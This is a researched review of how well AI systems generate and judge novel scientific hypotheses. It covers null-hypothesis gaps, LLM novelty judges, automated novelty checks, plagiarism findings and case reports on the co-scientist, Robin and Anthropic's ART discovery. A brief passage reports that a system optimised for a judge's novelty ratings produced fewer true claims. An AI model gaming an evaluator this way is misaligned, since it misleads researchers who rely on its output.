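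One puzzle was how the political mix of people's social media feeds over several months affects their feelings towards the opposing party. The authors predicted that changing the mix for six months would make no difference, because partisan hostility is rooted in stable identities. GPT-4o predicted that more opposing content would reduce hostility, and o3 predicted a reduction only among weak partisans. Occasionally, a model predicted no effect where the authors predicted one. When asked why studies disagree about how gut bacteria affect the lifespan of fruit flies, Gemma 3 12B proposed that the bacteria have no effect once the flies absorb equal nutrients, while the authors proposed an effect that depends on diet.

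In 90.6% of the cases where authors proposed a null, none of the models did. Neither more background nor web search closed this gap. The gap also appeared in 10,000 journal articles from 2026 that had no preprint, where authors proposed nulls in about 1% of cases and no model did so in more than 0.35%.

A program identified the nulls. In testing, it misclassified about one statement in 200, which could matter with rates this low. But it flagged only one in 10,000 of o1's responses as null, so false positives must be rare, at least in text written by models.

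The cause is less certain. Scientists publish few null results, so few appear in models' training data. Further training to follow instructions and please users might make models propose even fewer nulls, but the evidence is mixed. The instruction-trained versions of two small models proposed 71% and 91% fewer nulls than the originals, while a third model's version proposed 3% more. The prompt's request for "publishable" hypotheses may also have contributed, since null results are hard to publish. The authors also had an advantage because their hypotheses came from finished papers. Some may have had preliminary results or settled on the null only after seeing the data.

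Null hypotheses matter for coverage even though people seldom propose them. If a treatment does nothing, a pool of different explanations for how it works has zero coverage.

Bao and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in about 39 million papers in medicine and social science. The share of abstracts with a null statement had been rising, but it fell after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. This is weak evidence that AI caused the change, because the analysis does not identify which authors used a language model, and a null statement in an abstract may report a finding instead of a hypothesis. Language polishing is an unlikely cause, since the share did not change when a model polished 100,000 older abstracts.

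### How varied the hypotheses were

Given the same puzzle, the chat models tended to write hypotheses that resembled one another more than those of any other group did. To compare models with people, Bao and colleagues turned each puzzle and hypothesis into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtracted the puzzle's numbers from the hypothesis's. The difference represents the direction in which the hypothesis moved away from the puzzle. The reasoning models' hypotheses moved in a wider range of directions than the chat models' did, and their range did not differ significantly from that of hypotheses by human authors. This finding comes from the paper's fifth version, dated December 2026, and differs from the findings in earlier versions.

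The result is encouraging for reasoning models, but it concerns variety across thousands of puzzles, each of which every model answered only once. A model could take a different approach to each puzzle and still repeat itself when asked for 100 hypotheses about one of them. The survey therefore can't show whether reasoning models avoid the repetition that left Si's system with 200 distinct ideas out of 4,000. The measure also doesn't distinguish hypotheses that differ in their mechanism from those that differ only in the objects they mention.

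### Which hypotheses scientists would pursue

Scientists preferred hypotheses they considered probable. When Bao and colleagues compared the hypotheses each person rated, one extra point for probability was associated with a 0.31-point higher willingness to pursue the hypothesis, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. Biologists and medical researchers gave probability more weight than social scientists did.

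The scientists also preferred hypotheses that resembled their own. On a similarity scale with a maximum of 1, an increase of 0.1 was associated with ratings about 0.34 points higher for probability and 0.23 higher for feasibility, but 0.32 lower for novelty. Willingness to pursue the hypothesis was 0.13 points higher, even after accounting for those three ratings.

The high ratings for hypotheses similar to the scientists' own may reflect a bias towards familiar ideas, but they may also be justified. The scientists had already studied the puzzle, and many had presumably found evidence for their own hypothesis, which would also make a similar one more probable. The survey can't separate the two explanations. Ratings from experts who had not worked on the puzzle could help, though those experts would know less about it.

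Highly cited scientists were less willing to pursue the AI hypotheses, although they did not rate them significantly lower for novelty, feasibility or probability. They may already have had plenty of projects, or they may have disliked that the hypotheses came from an AI. A low willingness score is therefore poor evidence that a model generates bad hypotheses.

Scientists rated the AI hypotheses lowest in social science on all three qualities, though the differences between fields were small. Bao and colleagues suggest that models struggle where several theories compete and there is no consensus to reproduce. They acknowledge that fields may apply different standards, which would explain the gap equally well.

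### Automatic judges of novelty

Expert ratings are slow and expensive, so many developers use LLM judges instead. Bao and colleagues gave three LLM judges the same instructions and rating scale as the scientists. None of the judges' scores had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' scores on any quality. The scientists gave weak hypotheses low scores, while the judges scored nearly everything in the upper middle of the scale. Telling the judges to use extreme scores barely changed this.

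The judges also rated AI hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own. DeepSeek R1 gave them an average of 7.30, compared with 6.20 for the authors', and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave 6.67 and 4.36. No scientist in the survey rated the human hypotheses, so the survey can't show whether the judges were wrong. Si's reviewers also scored AI ideas 0.80 points higher for novelty before anyone carried the ideas out. But no expert has confirmed the 2.3-point lead in Gemini's scores.

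Bao and colleagues also tested whether automatic measures could tell which of two hypotheses a scientist had rated as more novel. They used 5,000 pairs of AI hypotheses, with a single scientist rating both members of each pair:

| Method | Agreement with scientists on novelty |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, scoring each hypothesis separately | 30% |
| o4-mini Deep Research, scoring each hypothesis separately | 43% |
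| Gemini 2.5 Flash, comparing the pair directly | 53% |
| o4-mini Deep Research, comparing the pair directly | 61% |

The judges often gave both hypotheses the same score, which counted as a miss, so the figures below 50% don't mean that they preferred the less novel hypothesis. Direct comparison forced a choice and raised agreement, but the choices changed when the researchers swapped the order or reworded the question.

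Simpler measures did no better than chance. These included the share of new word combinations, the distance in meaning between hypothesis and puzzle, and how surprising a hypothesis was to a language model. Surprise had almost no relation to scientists' judgments of novelty, although much the same measure had picked out published hypotheses fairly well on ResearchBench. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the ResearchBench test rewarded low surprise and did not assess novelty.

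Bao and colleagues got better results by training a 14-billion-parameter model on the scientists' own ratings to predict which of two hypotheses a scientist would rate higher. The biology version was right 69% of the time on novelty, 62% on feasibility and 67% on probability. Bao and colleagues compare this with a 61% agreement rate between independent reviewers of conference papers, but those reviewers judged different material, and the model also had the scientist's own hypotheses as a guide to that person's views. The model may be useful for finding hypotheses that scientists will like, but it would also learn their preference for the familiar.

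### High ratings and true hypotheses

In the survey, novelty meant going beyond the background supplied with the puzzle. One practice question was about pupils in city schools who did poorly in science. Its background included earlier research on class size, so participants had to recognise that blaming class size was the less novel answer. Under this definition, a hypothesis can get a high score even if someone published it years ago, unless the rater knows of the earlier work or searches the literature.

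The puzzles also contributed to the hypotheses being rated. The program that wrote them received the authors' hypotheses so that it could avoid revealing them. Two people checked 300 puzzles, and one judged that 92% gave no clue to the direction of the authors' answer, while the other put the figure at 82%. But a puzzle could still name the right variable, as ProjectionBench's questions could. One asked how the choice of lead salt affects the quality of a solar cell film. The ratings therefore apply to answers to questions that a scientist had already found worth asking.

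No one has tested the survey's hypotheses, so it is unknown whether the ones scientists rated as probable are true more often than the rest. Experts can agree and still be wrong, as geologists once were about continental drift.

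## Checking whether an idea is new

An idea can be new to the system that proposes it, to experts in the field, or to the literature. Suppose a model's training data end in June, a little-read journal publishes an idea in July, and the model proposes the same idea in August without searching. The idea is new to the system and to every expert who missed the article, but not to the literature. Some experts can also know an idea that is not yet in the literature, like the finding the London laboratory had made but not yet published.

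Whether an idea is new to the literature also depends on which literature it is compared with and when. Liu and Zhai (2026), in *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*, start from the principle that a paper is novel only relative to some body of earlier work. *Enabling AI Scientists to Recognize Innovation* (2025) notes that novelty labels go out of date, because ideas that experts call novel today soon become established knowledge.

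### How an automated check works

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, describe a check called ClaimNov that has four main steps:

1. A language model extracts the proposal's claims, usually two or three, and labels each as a problem, a method, a resource or a result.
2. A search program finds the most similar claims of the same type in a collection of earlier papers.
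3. A language model rates how fully each earlier claim covers the new one, from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (completely).
4. A stronger model reads the matches and accepts or rejects the proposal. If it rejects the proposal, it names the earlier paper.

ClaimNov also gives each claim a score:

novelty = 1 − Σ 0.5^(i−1) eᵢ / Σ 0.5^(i−1)

Here eᵢ is the rating of the i-th strongest match, rescaled to the range 0 to 1. Suppose one earlier claim covers the new one completely and nine others are unrelated to it. The new claim then scores about 0.5, or half new, even though it has already been published in full. This is a good reason to have the final model read the matches themselves instead of relying on the score.

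Any of the steps can fail. The first may leave out what made the idea distinctive, and the search may miss the one relevant paper. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025) tested the check built into the AI Scientist, the predecessor of AI-Scientist-v2. The check queries Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research papers, and reads up to ten results per query. It labelled all ten of the system's ideas and both seed ideas as novel. One of the system's ideas was micro-batching, a well-known technique for training models on small portions of data at a time.

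ClaimNov did far better in its developers' tests. They had a model disguise 95 recent machine-learning papers as new proposals in four ways, from changing the voice to rebuilding the argument on a different theoretical basis. ClaimNov rejected 367 of the 380 disguised papers and named the right source for 366. It also rejected only 1.5% of 400 machine-written ideas that later papers partly carried out. But for each disguised paper, the collection held only the source and at most 19 others, so the test shows that ClaimNov compares claims well, but not that it could find the source among millions of papers.

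Good papers usually contain some old ideas, so a check also shouldn't reject a proposal for one borrowed part. When Liu and colleagues added an earlier paper's contribution to each of 100 new proposals, ClaimNov kept 91 and the best existing check kept 76. Many research systems may have no check. Of the 24 working systems that Ding and colleagues surveyed, only 38% report any method for checking novelty.

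### Distance between texts

A cheaper method uses embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Texts with similar meanings should get similar lists. A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The simplest novelty score is then

novelty = 1 − highest similarity to any earlier text

Suppose the literature contains the claim "Doctors carry infection from autopsies to mothers on their hands". The similarities below are invented to show how the score can go wrong:

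| Proposed idea | Similarity | Novelty score | What it really is |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Residue from the dissecting room reaches the delivery ward with the students" | 0.60 | 0.40 | An old idea in new words |
| "Doctors carry infection from mothers to other mothers on their hands" | 0.95 | 0.05 | A new idea in familiar words |

A check that calls anything above 0.3 new would get both wrong.

Ordinary paraphrasing is less of a problem than this example suggests. Liu and Zhai tested novelty measures by changing the collection of earlier papers and checking whether the score moved in the right direction. For a measure based on the nearest earlier paper, adding an exact copy lowered the score every time, and adding a paraphrase lowered it 99% of the time. But the lowered score may still be above the threshold for calling an idea new.

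The measure did worse when Liu and Zhai spread a quarter of a paper's claims over different earlier papers, with the score falling in only 66% of cases. They also collected 197 real cases in which a reviewer had disputed a paper's novelty by naming an earlier one. Adding the named paper lowered the score in only 25% of them. In the rest, the score didn't change because some other paper was already closer. The named paper was typically the eighth closest, so a measure that used the nearest 20 papers could have caught many of these cases.

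Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, found a real example of the second error in the table. They gave models the background papers behind published work, asked for research questions, and compared these with the questions the published papers had addressed. Measured by distance from the background, the published papers' questions were slightly less novel. With one background paper, their average similarity to it was 0.61, compared with 0.59 for GPT-5.5's questions. But when two experts compared 50 pairs without knowing the source, both found the published paper's question less obvious more often than GPT-5.5's. One preferred the published paper's question in 39 pairs and GPT-5.5's in seven, and the other preferred them in 28 and 19.

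Two LLM judges preferred GPT-5.5's questions instead, one in 41 of the 50 pairs and the other in 26. The experts said that many of the generated questions looked like research gaps but were narrow and tied to the background papers. The comparison was somewhat unfair to GPT-5.5, because a model had reconstructed the other questions from finished papers, with the benefit of hindsight.

### Improbability to a language model

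Other measures treat an idea as new if a language model assigns its text a low probability. The usual measure is perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average surprise used in the ResearchBench ranking study. If a model gives each word a one-in-20 chance, the perplexity is 20.

*Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact* (Zhang and Evans, 2025) calculated the perplexity (improbability under a language model) of more than two million abstracts. The papers appeared just after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised them. Papers on year-end lists of breakthroughs had higher perplexity on average, as did papers that a panel of 11 scientists nominated as surprising. But the papers with the highest perplexity were over-represented among both the most celebrated and the most dismissed. High perplexity may therefore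 identify work likely to divide opinion, but it does not distinguish breakthroughs from mistakes.

Wording affects perplexity too. When Zhang and Evans replaced words in the abstracts with synonyms, the scores shifted by up to about half a standard deviation. They consider this marginal, and it may be when comparing averages over thousands of papers. But a shift of that size could move a single proposal from the 50th percentile to about the 69th. This may partly explain why Bao and colleagues found almost no relation between surprise and scientists' novelty ratings of individual hypotheses.

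### Looking for the source

A person who suspects copying can search much harder than a reviewer who is only asked for a rating. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts in natural language processing to assume that AI-written research was plagiarised and to look for its source. The experts examined 50 documents: 36 new proposals written with Si and colleagues' system, four proposals that Si and colleagues had published as examples, and ten example papers from the AI Scientist.

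The experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (its method matches one or two earlier papers point by point). A score of 4 meant that much of the method combined two or three earlier works. Gupta and Pruthi counted scores of 4 and 5 as plagiarism and wrote to the earlier papers' authors to confirm each case.

| Score | Experts' ratings | Confirmed by the earlier papers' authors |
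|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9 documents (18%) | 7 documents (14%) |
| 4 | 9 documents (18%) | 5 documents (10%) |
| 4 or 5 | 18 documents (36%) | 12 documents (24%) |

Only two of the 50 documents scored 1. The gap between 36% and 24% includes cases where the earlier authors could not be reached and others where they lowered the score. Five of the 12 confirmed cases were among the 14 published examples, which developers had presumably chosen to show their systems at their best.

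One proposal, "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", was about estimating how unsure a language model is of its answers. Each part of its method matched a part of a 2023 paper but used different terms, such as "resonance graph" for "weighted adjacency matrix". The reviewers in Si and colleagues' study had not noticed the match, so the idea seemed new to them although it had already been published. The 2023 paper came out before the model's training data ended and may have been in that data, but nobody knows whether the model took the method from the paper or produced it independently. Calling the proposal plagiarism assumes that the model took the method, while the experts' scores only show that the two methods are similar.

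To test automatic detectors, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o rewrite 480 papers as disguised proposals:

| Detector | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Model shown the proposal and its source | 89.0% | 88.8% |
| Model using Semantic Scholar | 68.5% | 51.3% |
| Model relying on memory | 32.7% | 1.3% |

OpenScholar, which searches 45 million papers, and Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism detector, caught none of the 36 disguised proposals. The models usually recognised a copy when given the source, so most of the misses came from the search. ClaimNov's small collections made that step easy. All the proposals in this test were copies, so it doesn't show how often the detectors would flag original work. In Si and colleagues' own system, a similar check had removed only about 1% of proposals.

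The study's main weakness is that it has no matched human baseline. The experts didn't search for the sources of human proposals, and Gupta and Pruthi compared human and AI work only by title. If equally suspicious experts had found that 24% of human proposals borrowed just as heavily, we would learn little about AI from the result. Telling the experts to assume plagiarism may also have raised the scores, and in four cases the earlier papers' authors lowered them by two points or more. Those authors may have been biased too, since people can be quick to see their own work in someone else's. But the experts had limited time, so they probably missed some sources. The study gives good evidence that reviewers can rate an old idea as new, but weak evidence that AI copies more than people do.

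### Models' verdicts and reviewers' verdicts

*Is this Idea Novel?* (Schopf and Färber, 2026) tested whether models judge novelty as human reviewers do. Its benchmark, RINoBench, contains 1,381 ideas from papers submitted in 2022 and 2023 to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. ICLR reviewers had rated each paper's novelty. Schopf and Färber kept papers on which the reviewers roughly agreed and converted the ratings to a scale from 1 (not novel) to 5 (highly innovative). Seven models received a summary of each idea and the abstracts of related papers, then gave a score and their reasons for it.

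The main measure was macro-F1, the average of the F1 values for the five possible scores. GPT-5 did best, with 17.2 out of 100. Picking scores at random would get about 18.5, given how many of the 277 test ideas have each score. GPT-5's scores were off by 0.93 points on average, while a program that always answered 3 would be off by 0.86.

No model identified any of the 15 ideas that reviewers had considered not novel. The models mostly answered 3 or 4, calling the ideas fairly new, even though their reasons covered most of the reviewers' arguments. For arguments about what was already known, GPT-5's recall was about 90%.

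Some of the disagreement may come from the reviewers' ratings. ICLR reviewers rated "novelty and significance" together, and they had read whole papers, including the results, while the models had not. Liu and Zhai examined the ICLR papers with the highest and lowest novelty ratings and found that the ratings matched the decision to accept or reject at least 93.5% of the time. Among accepted papers alone, none of the automatic measures they tested tracked the ratings. A model could therefore do badly on RINoBench because it can't predict how well the experiments went.

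*Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid et al., 2026) built a cleaner test from the text of ICLR 2026 reviews. It included highly rated papers if reviewers praised their originality and poorly rated papers if reviewers disputed it. Papers whose reviewers disagreed with each other about originality were excluded. Claude Opus 4.6 reached a macro-F1 of 80.5 when it judged these ideas one at a time, so some models can tell the extremes apart.

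The verdicts were very unstable, though. In another test, the judge had to pick the more novel of two ideas, a highly rated human one and a machine-written one. One prompt included a sentence stating that conference reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not. Removing that sentence lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 52.6 points and changed its verdict on 55.8% of the pairs. Sternlicht and colleagues assumed that the human idea was always the more novel, and a computer science professor who checked 30 pairs agreed on all of them. But the instability doesn't depend on that assumption, because opposite verdicts on the same pair can't both be right.

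Searching the literature helped only some judges and could mislead them. One judge correctly called a combination of two concepts novel, but after receiving papers on each concept separately, it dismissed the idea as a direct combination of existing ingredients. Two specialised novelty checkers, including the AI Scientist's, scored 8 to 29 points lower than the cheapest ordinary prompt.

### Searching for unusual ideas

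*Evaluating LLMs' Divergent Thinking Capabilities for Scientific Idea Generation with Minimal Context* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces LiveIdeaBench, which gives a model a single scientific keyword and asks for an idea of about 100 words. The benchmark covers 1,180 keywords and 41 models. At least three LLM judges score each idea for originality without searching the literature. The model must find its own problem, which few tests require, but the score only shows whether other models rate an idea as original. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that the judges may misjudge concepts beyond their knowledge.

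In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) instead tried to find sensible ideas that researchers are unlikely to propose. They reduced 16,068 papers about language models to 273 recurring concepts, which they call idea atoms. One model learned which atoms tend to appear together in a paper, and another learned from authors' past work which combinations a research community is in a position to propose. A program scored all 3,353,896 possible sets of three atoms for coherence and for how unlikely researchers were to propose them, and kept the 300 with the best combined scores. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote up each of these sets as a research idea.

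The program's 300 ideas were as diverse as about 225 completely different ones, by a standard measure. The equivalent figure was 57 when Claude chose its own sets of atoms in 300 separate requests, and 198 when it chose all 300 sets in one request. The evidence on quality is weaker. Ten raters gave the program's ideas and Claude's separately requested ones the same average score, 4.03, but ideas from random sets of atoms scored 3.75. Since Claude wrote up every set, it may have made even poor combinations sound reasonable. Two of the paper's authors co-founded a company that sells research-discovery tools.

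Artiles and colleagues also rebuilt the system with data from before 2025 and checked whether its top 10,000 combinations appeared in papers from 2025. When it ranked by coherence alone, it found 762 of the 2,424 combinations in those papers, compared with 21 expected by chance. Only 29 of the 762 were new combinations, compared with 12 expected by chance. Giving some weight to how unlikely researchers were to reach a combination raised the number of new ones to 40, but giving this nearly all the weight reduced the total found to zero. One year may be too short for this test, because this weighting favors combinations that researchers are unlikely to reach soon.

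### New, true and generated

A single earlier paper can show that an idea is old, but a search that finds nothing may have missed a paper. A new idea may also be false. When Yang and Shi optimised a system for a judge's ratings of novelty and quality, fewer of its claims were true. Showing that an idea is both new and true takes a thorough search and an experiment.

Even that would not show that the system generated the idea. Suppose a researcher gives a system 300 hypotheses of her own and asks for the one least like anything in the literature. The system's choice could pass every novelty check even though the researcher thought of it. Artiles and colleagues' program does something similar on a much larger scale. It selects among sets of atoms that a computer can list in full, and their novelty comes from how it selects them. Claude generates something only afterwards, when it works out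 how three given concepts could become a project.

A system can also generate an idea that is already in the literature. If the model behind the "resonance graph" proposal had no exposure to the 2023 paper, it generated a publishable method independently, but a perfect novelty check would still have rejected the proposal.

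## Case reports of AI discoveries in science

A case report describes a single occasion on which researchers credited an AI system with a discovery. Most of these reports include an experiment or a proof, so they give better grounds for believing a hypothesis than expert ratings do. They are less helpful in showing where the hypothesis came from, because few of the people involved set out to measure that. Four questions help to work out how much the system contributed:

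- Who chose the problem?
- Who supplied the candidates or the materials?
- Who picked the hypothesis to test?
- What had someone already published?

### The co-scientist's loop

Google's AI co-scientist is a group of agents that all run on the same language model, Gemini 2.0. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an AI co-scientist*, explain how it works. A scientist gives it a research goal, which can be one sentence or a long document with hundreds of papers attached, and can add her own hypotheses at any point. Six kinds of agent then work on the goal:

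1. The generation agent searches the literature, simulates debates between experts and writes the first hypotheses.
2. The reflection agent reviews them as a journal's referee would and filters out those that look wrong or already known.
3. The ranking agent pits hypotheses against each other in simulated debates and rates them by their wins and losses.
4. The evolution agent combines, simplifies and extends the highest-rated hypotheses.
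5. The proximity agent groups similar hypotheses and helps to remove duplicates.
6. The meta-review agent collects recurring criticisms and adds them to the other agents' prompts for the next round.

The ratings use Elo, a system that comes from chess. In its standard form, the chance that hypothesis A beats hypothesis B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are their ratings. A hypothesis rated 1,400 should beat one rated 1,200 about 76% of the time. But Gemini decides who wins each debate, so a high rating means that a hypothesis persuades the same model that wrote it, which may have little to do with whether it is true.

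The loop also makes coverage depend on selection. If a rough version of the right idea loses its early debates, the evolution agent may never develop it, so the final pool may not contain it. A log of every hypothesis from every round would show how often this happens, but the scientist receives an overview of the top-ranked hypotheses.

### How cf-PICIs spread between species

Phages are viruses that infect bacteria. A phage has a head, which carries its DNA, and a tail, which attaches to certain bacteria and so determines which it can infect. José Penadés's laboratory at Imperial College London studies pieces of bacterial DNA that use phages to move between cells. One family of these, the capsid-forming phage-inducible chromosomal islands (cf-PICIs), make their own small heads but no tails. They have to get tails from phages, most of which infect only a narrow range of bacteria, yet cf-PICIs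 are found in many bacterial species.

Penadés and Tiago Costa, a structural biologist at Imperial, found the explanation by experiment. When a cell bursts, it releases heads without tails, which attach outside the cell to loose tails from various phages. The same kind of head can therefore enter different species, depending on the tail it picks up. In The Cognitive Revolution's interview *What did Google's AI Co-Scientist "Discover"?*, Penadés said the team had missed this for years because it assumed that cells released only complete, infective particles.

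Costa first asked the co-scientist how bacteria start conjugation, another way of passing on DNA, and received five hypotheses. He realised that testing the top one would take many months. Penadés then suggested asking about cf-PICIs instead, because the team already knew the answer but had not published it. Within two days, according to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines*, the system returned five ranked explanations. The first was that cf-PICIs widen their host range by using tails from different phages. Gottweis, Penadés and colleagues reported in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* (Cell, 2025) that this matched the experimental finding.

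The match was only partial. The system correctly suggested looking at two proteins, the adapter and the connector. The team knew that these proteins determine which tail a head accepts. But Penadés said that the system gave only the final picture, without explaining how heads and tails come together, and that it left out many of the new concepts in the team's paper.

Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025) reports that the researchers gave the system Costa's introduction and list of references along with his research question. Levey's *Google's AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers* adds that the system drew on web searches, databases and private documents that people had submitted.

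New Scientist's *Can Google's new research assistant AI give scientists 'superpowers'?* (2025) then reported that these materials included a 2023 paper by the team about how cf-PICIs steal phage tails. At the time, the researchers thought the elements could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell. "Everything was already published, but in different bits," Penadés told the magazine. He said the system had put everything together.

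Sceptics can fairly say that the researchers had supplied most of the hypothesis. The 2023 paper described the stolen tails and the question mentioned the many species, so the system only needed to drop the restriction to a single cell. New Scientist suggests the system may have missed that restriction. The introduction and references probably reflected some hindsight too, since the team knew the answer before it ran the test. Maria Liakata, a professor of natural language processing at Queen Mary University in London, told Horizons she wasn't surprised that an AI could combine existing information into new knowledge, and called the Google study "more of a showcase paper".

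On the other hand, the researchers knew the 2023 paper better than anyone, and it still took them years to get past the restriction. Penadés also tried other AI systems already on the market. None found the answer, and some failed even when he gave them the paper describing it, so the materials evidently didn't make the answer obvious. The co-scientist also proposed that cf-PICIs might spread by conjugation, which the laboratory has since begun to investigate.

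The system did generate something, as its defenders say, because the 2023 paper had tied the tails to a single cell and nobody had supplied the wider hypothesis. But it started from about the same position as someone handed the key source paper, and anyone who considers recombination a form of selection would give it even less credit. The case is therefore weak evidence of what the system could do with the question alone. Researchers could measure that by running the question 100 times with the 2023 paper and 100 times without it, using a model whose training data end before the team published its result.

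### Drugs for leukaemia and liver fibrosis

In the co-scientist's two other biomedical cases, scientists did much of the selecting. For acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, they asked for an existing drug that could stop leukaemia cells from multiplying. For liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue, they asked which epigenetic changes (changes in how genes are switched on and off that leave the DNA sequence as it was) help to form the cells that produce scars. DeepLearning.AI's *AI co-scientist* gives the number of proposals at each stage, from which the last row below follows:

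| | Leukaemia | Liver fibrosis |
|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked proposals | 30 | 15 |
| Proposals that experts chose to test | 5 | 3 |
| Proposals that worked in the laboratory | 3 | 2 |
| Possible success rate for the whole list | 10% to 93% | 13% to 93% |

Three successes out of five is a rate of 60%, but this reflects the experts' choices as well as the system's. The rate for the whole list could be anywhere from three in 30, if none of the 25 untested leukaemia proposals works, to 28 in 30, if they all do. Testing five of the 30 at random would have given a rough estimate of the system's own rate. Testing five drugs that the experts picked without seeing the list would have shown whether the list helped them.

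Gottweis and colleagues describe finding new uses for drugs as a search through a large but constrained set of drugs and diseases. Since researchers could list that set, naming an existing drug is selection, even if nobody has tried it for that disease. Two of the suggestions from Gottweis and colleagues' AI system, binimetinib and pacritinib, already had preclinical evidence behind them, while the paper presents others, such as leflunomide, as completely new uses.

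The system had more to generate in the liver work, because it had to propose a biological target before anyone could choose a drug to act on it. Gottweis and colleagues consider proposing a target much more uncertain than finding a new use for a drug. Two of the three proposals tested reduced scarring in organoids, small laboratory-grown models of the liver, without being toxic to other cells. But the researchers had already decided to look for epigenetic changes, and the known proteins that control these changes also form a finite list.

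ArnoldIT's blog post *Google AI* (2025) relays the objection that researchers had already studied the drugs as treatments for liver fibrosis. If so, the system may have taken the idea from earlier studies. The laboratory results would still be valid, but they would be better evidence that the system can select hypotheses than that it can generate them.

### Robin and the Chalmers yeast laboratory

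Google DeepMind (2026) announced the co-scientist's publication in Nature on 19 May. Nature also published a study that month of Robin, a system built by the research organisation FutureHouse. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues first described the system in *Robin* (2025). Unlike the co-scientist in the cases above, Robin analysed the results of its experiments and used them to propose the next ones.

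People chose dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness, as the disease to study. The AI system Robin searched the literature and proposed helping a layer of cells behind the retina clear away debris. It then suggested drugs, people tested them in the laboratory, and Robin analysed the data. It arrived at ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already used to treat glaucoma. Ghareeb and colleagues state that nobody had previously proposed ripasudil for dry macular degeneration.

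Robin's contribution varied by stage. No one gave it the strategy of clearing debris, though the literature it searched may have contained a similar idea. It selected the drug, ripasudil, from existing ones. Robin also proposed an experiment to find out why ripasudil worked, and its analysis showed increased activity in ABCA1, a gene for a pump that moves fats out of cells. Robin could not have recalled this measurement from its training data. But the experiment produced a list of genes whose activity had changed, so singling out ABCA1 was again closer to selection.

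In September 2026, Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden announced a system that does research on brewer's yeast. It combines language models with automated reasoning and an updated version of Eve, a laboratory robot originally designed for drug discovery. Wik (2026) reports in *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* that the researchers gave the system earlier studies and information about the yeast's genome and metabolism. The system identified questions, recommended experiments, evaluated the results and revised its hypotheses.

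*Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that did more to find its own problems than the co-scientist or Robin did, although the researchers had already chosen the organism and the kind of experiment. The paper reports new interactions between chemicals. For example, glutamate slowed yeast growth further when spermine was already slowing it. A computer can list every pair of chemicals in a database, so proposing that two of them interact is close to selection. Explaining why they interact would require more generation. Ross King, the study's senior author, says that people are still essential for setting research priorities and interpreting the wider significance of results.

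### Anthropic's search through viral DNA

Anthropic wrote in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that Claude had made a molecular biology discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The company's researchers had chosen reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, as a test case (Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*). The agents searched a collection of 1.9 billion protein clusters.

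According to Zhang Mengran's *AI智能体自主发现未知酶系统* (2026), a report for China's Science and Technology Daily, the search began with a single prompt asking for noteworthy new reverse transcriptases. About 950 AI agents worked for 21 hours. They gathered more than 200,000 of the enzymes, picked out 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20, according to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026). One agent was examining the DNA beside an unusual enzyme in a phage when it noticed a long row of evenly spaced repeats. It compared the enzyme with known families, counted the repeats, searched the literature and submitted the system for human review.

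Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. In the laboratory, human scientists found that a phage produces distinct short RNA molecules from the repeats when it infects Staphylococcus bacteria. Nobody yet knows what ART does, and no experiment has shown that it can edit genes.

Narrowing 200,000 enzymes to 20, or about one in 10,000, was selection, but noticing the repeats was a different kind of achievement. Yoon and colleagues point out that ordinary search programs only sort DNA by features specified in advance, and Anthropic's prompt reportedly asked for interesting enzymes in general. Agents often failed at noticing patterns in MechHypoBench, where they had to find a pattern in the data before they could explain it. Claude did have a famous precedent, though. CRISPR, which scientists now use to edit genes, also began as an odd repeat in bacterial DNA,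 so the biology literature already contained a good reason to take repeats seriously.

Some biologists objected to the word "discovery". O'Donnell (2026), in MIT Technology Review's *When can we say AI made a scientific discovery?*, stressed that the agents had found a new pattern around a known enzyme. One biologist argued in a widely shared post that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. This objection concerns how much the finding matters, and is compatible with the agents having found the pattern themselves. Yoon and colleagues suggest that the short RNAs direct the enzyme, but no experiment has tested this. The case therefore shows that agents can notice a pattern that needs explaining, but provides hardly any evidence that they can explain it.

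Outside scientists also disagreed about how much the agents had done on their own. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin said such systems do grunt work under expert direction, and noted that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London thought an agent had taken a broad direction and used its own judgment about what mattered in the data.

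Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says he had already found the same pattern. He had kept drafts of his dissertation and analyses of these systems on a private Claude account. According to Recul, he doesn't accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work, but he suspects that the search relied more on earlier knowledge and human direction than the company's description implies. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of press coverage, reports that Anthropic denies its team learned from his conversations with Claude. Mestre's work is unpublished, so outsiders cannot yet compare it with Anthropic's.

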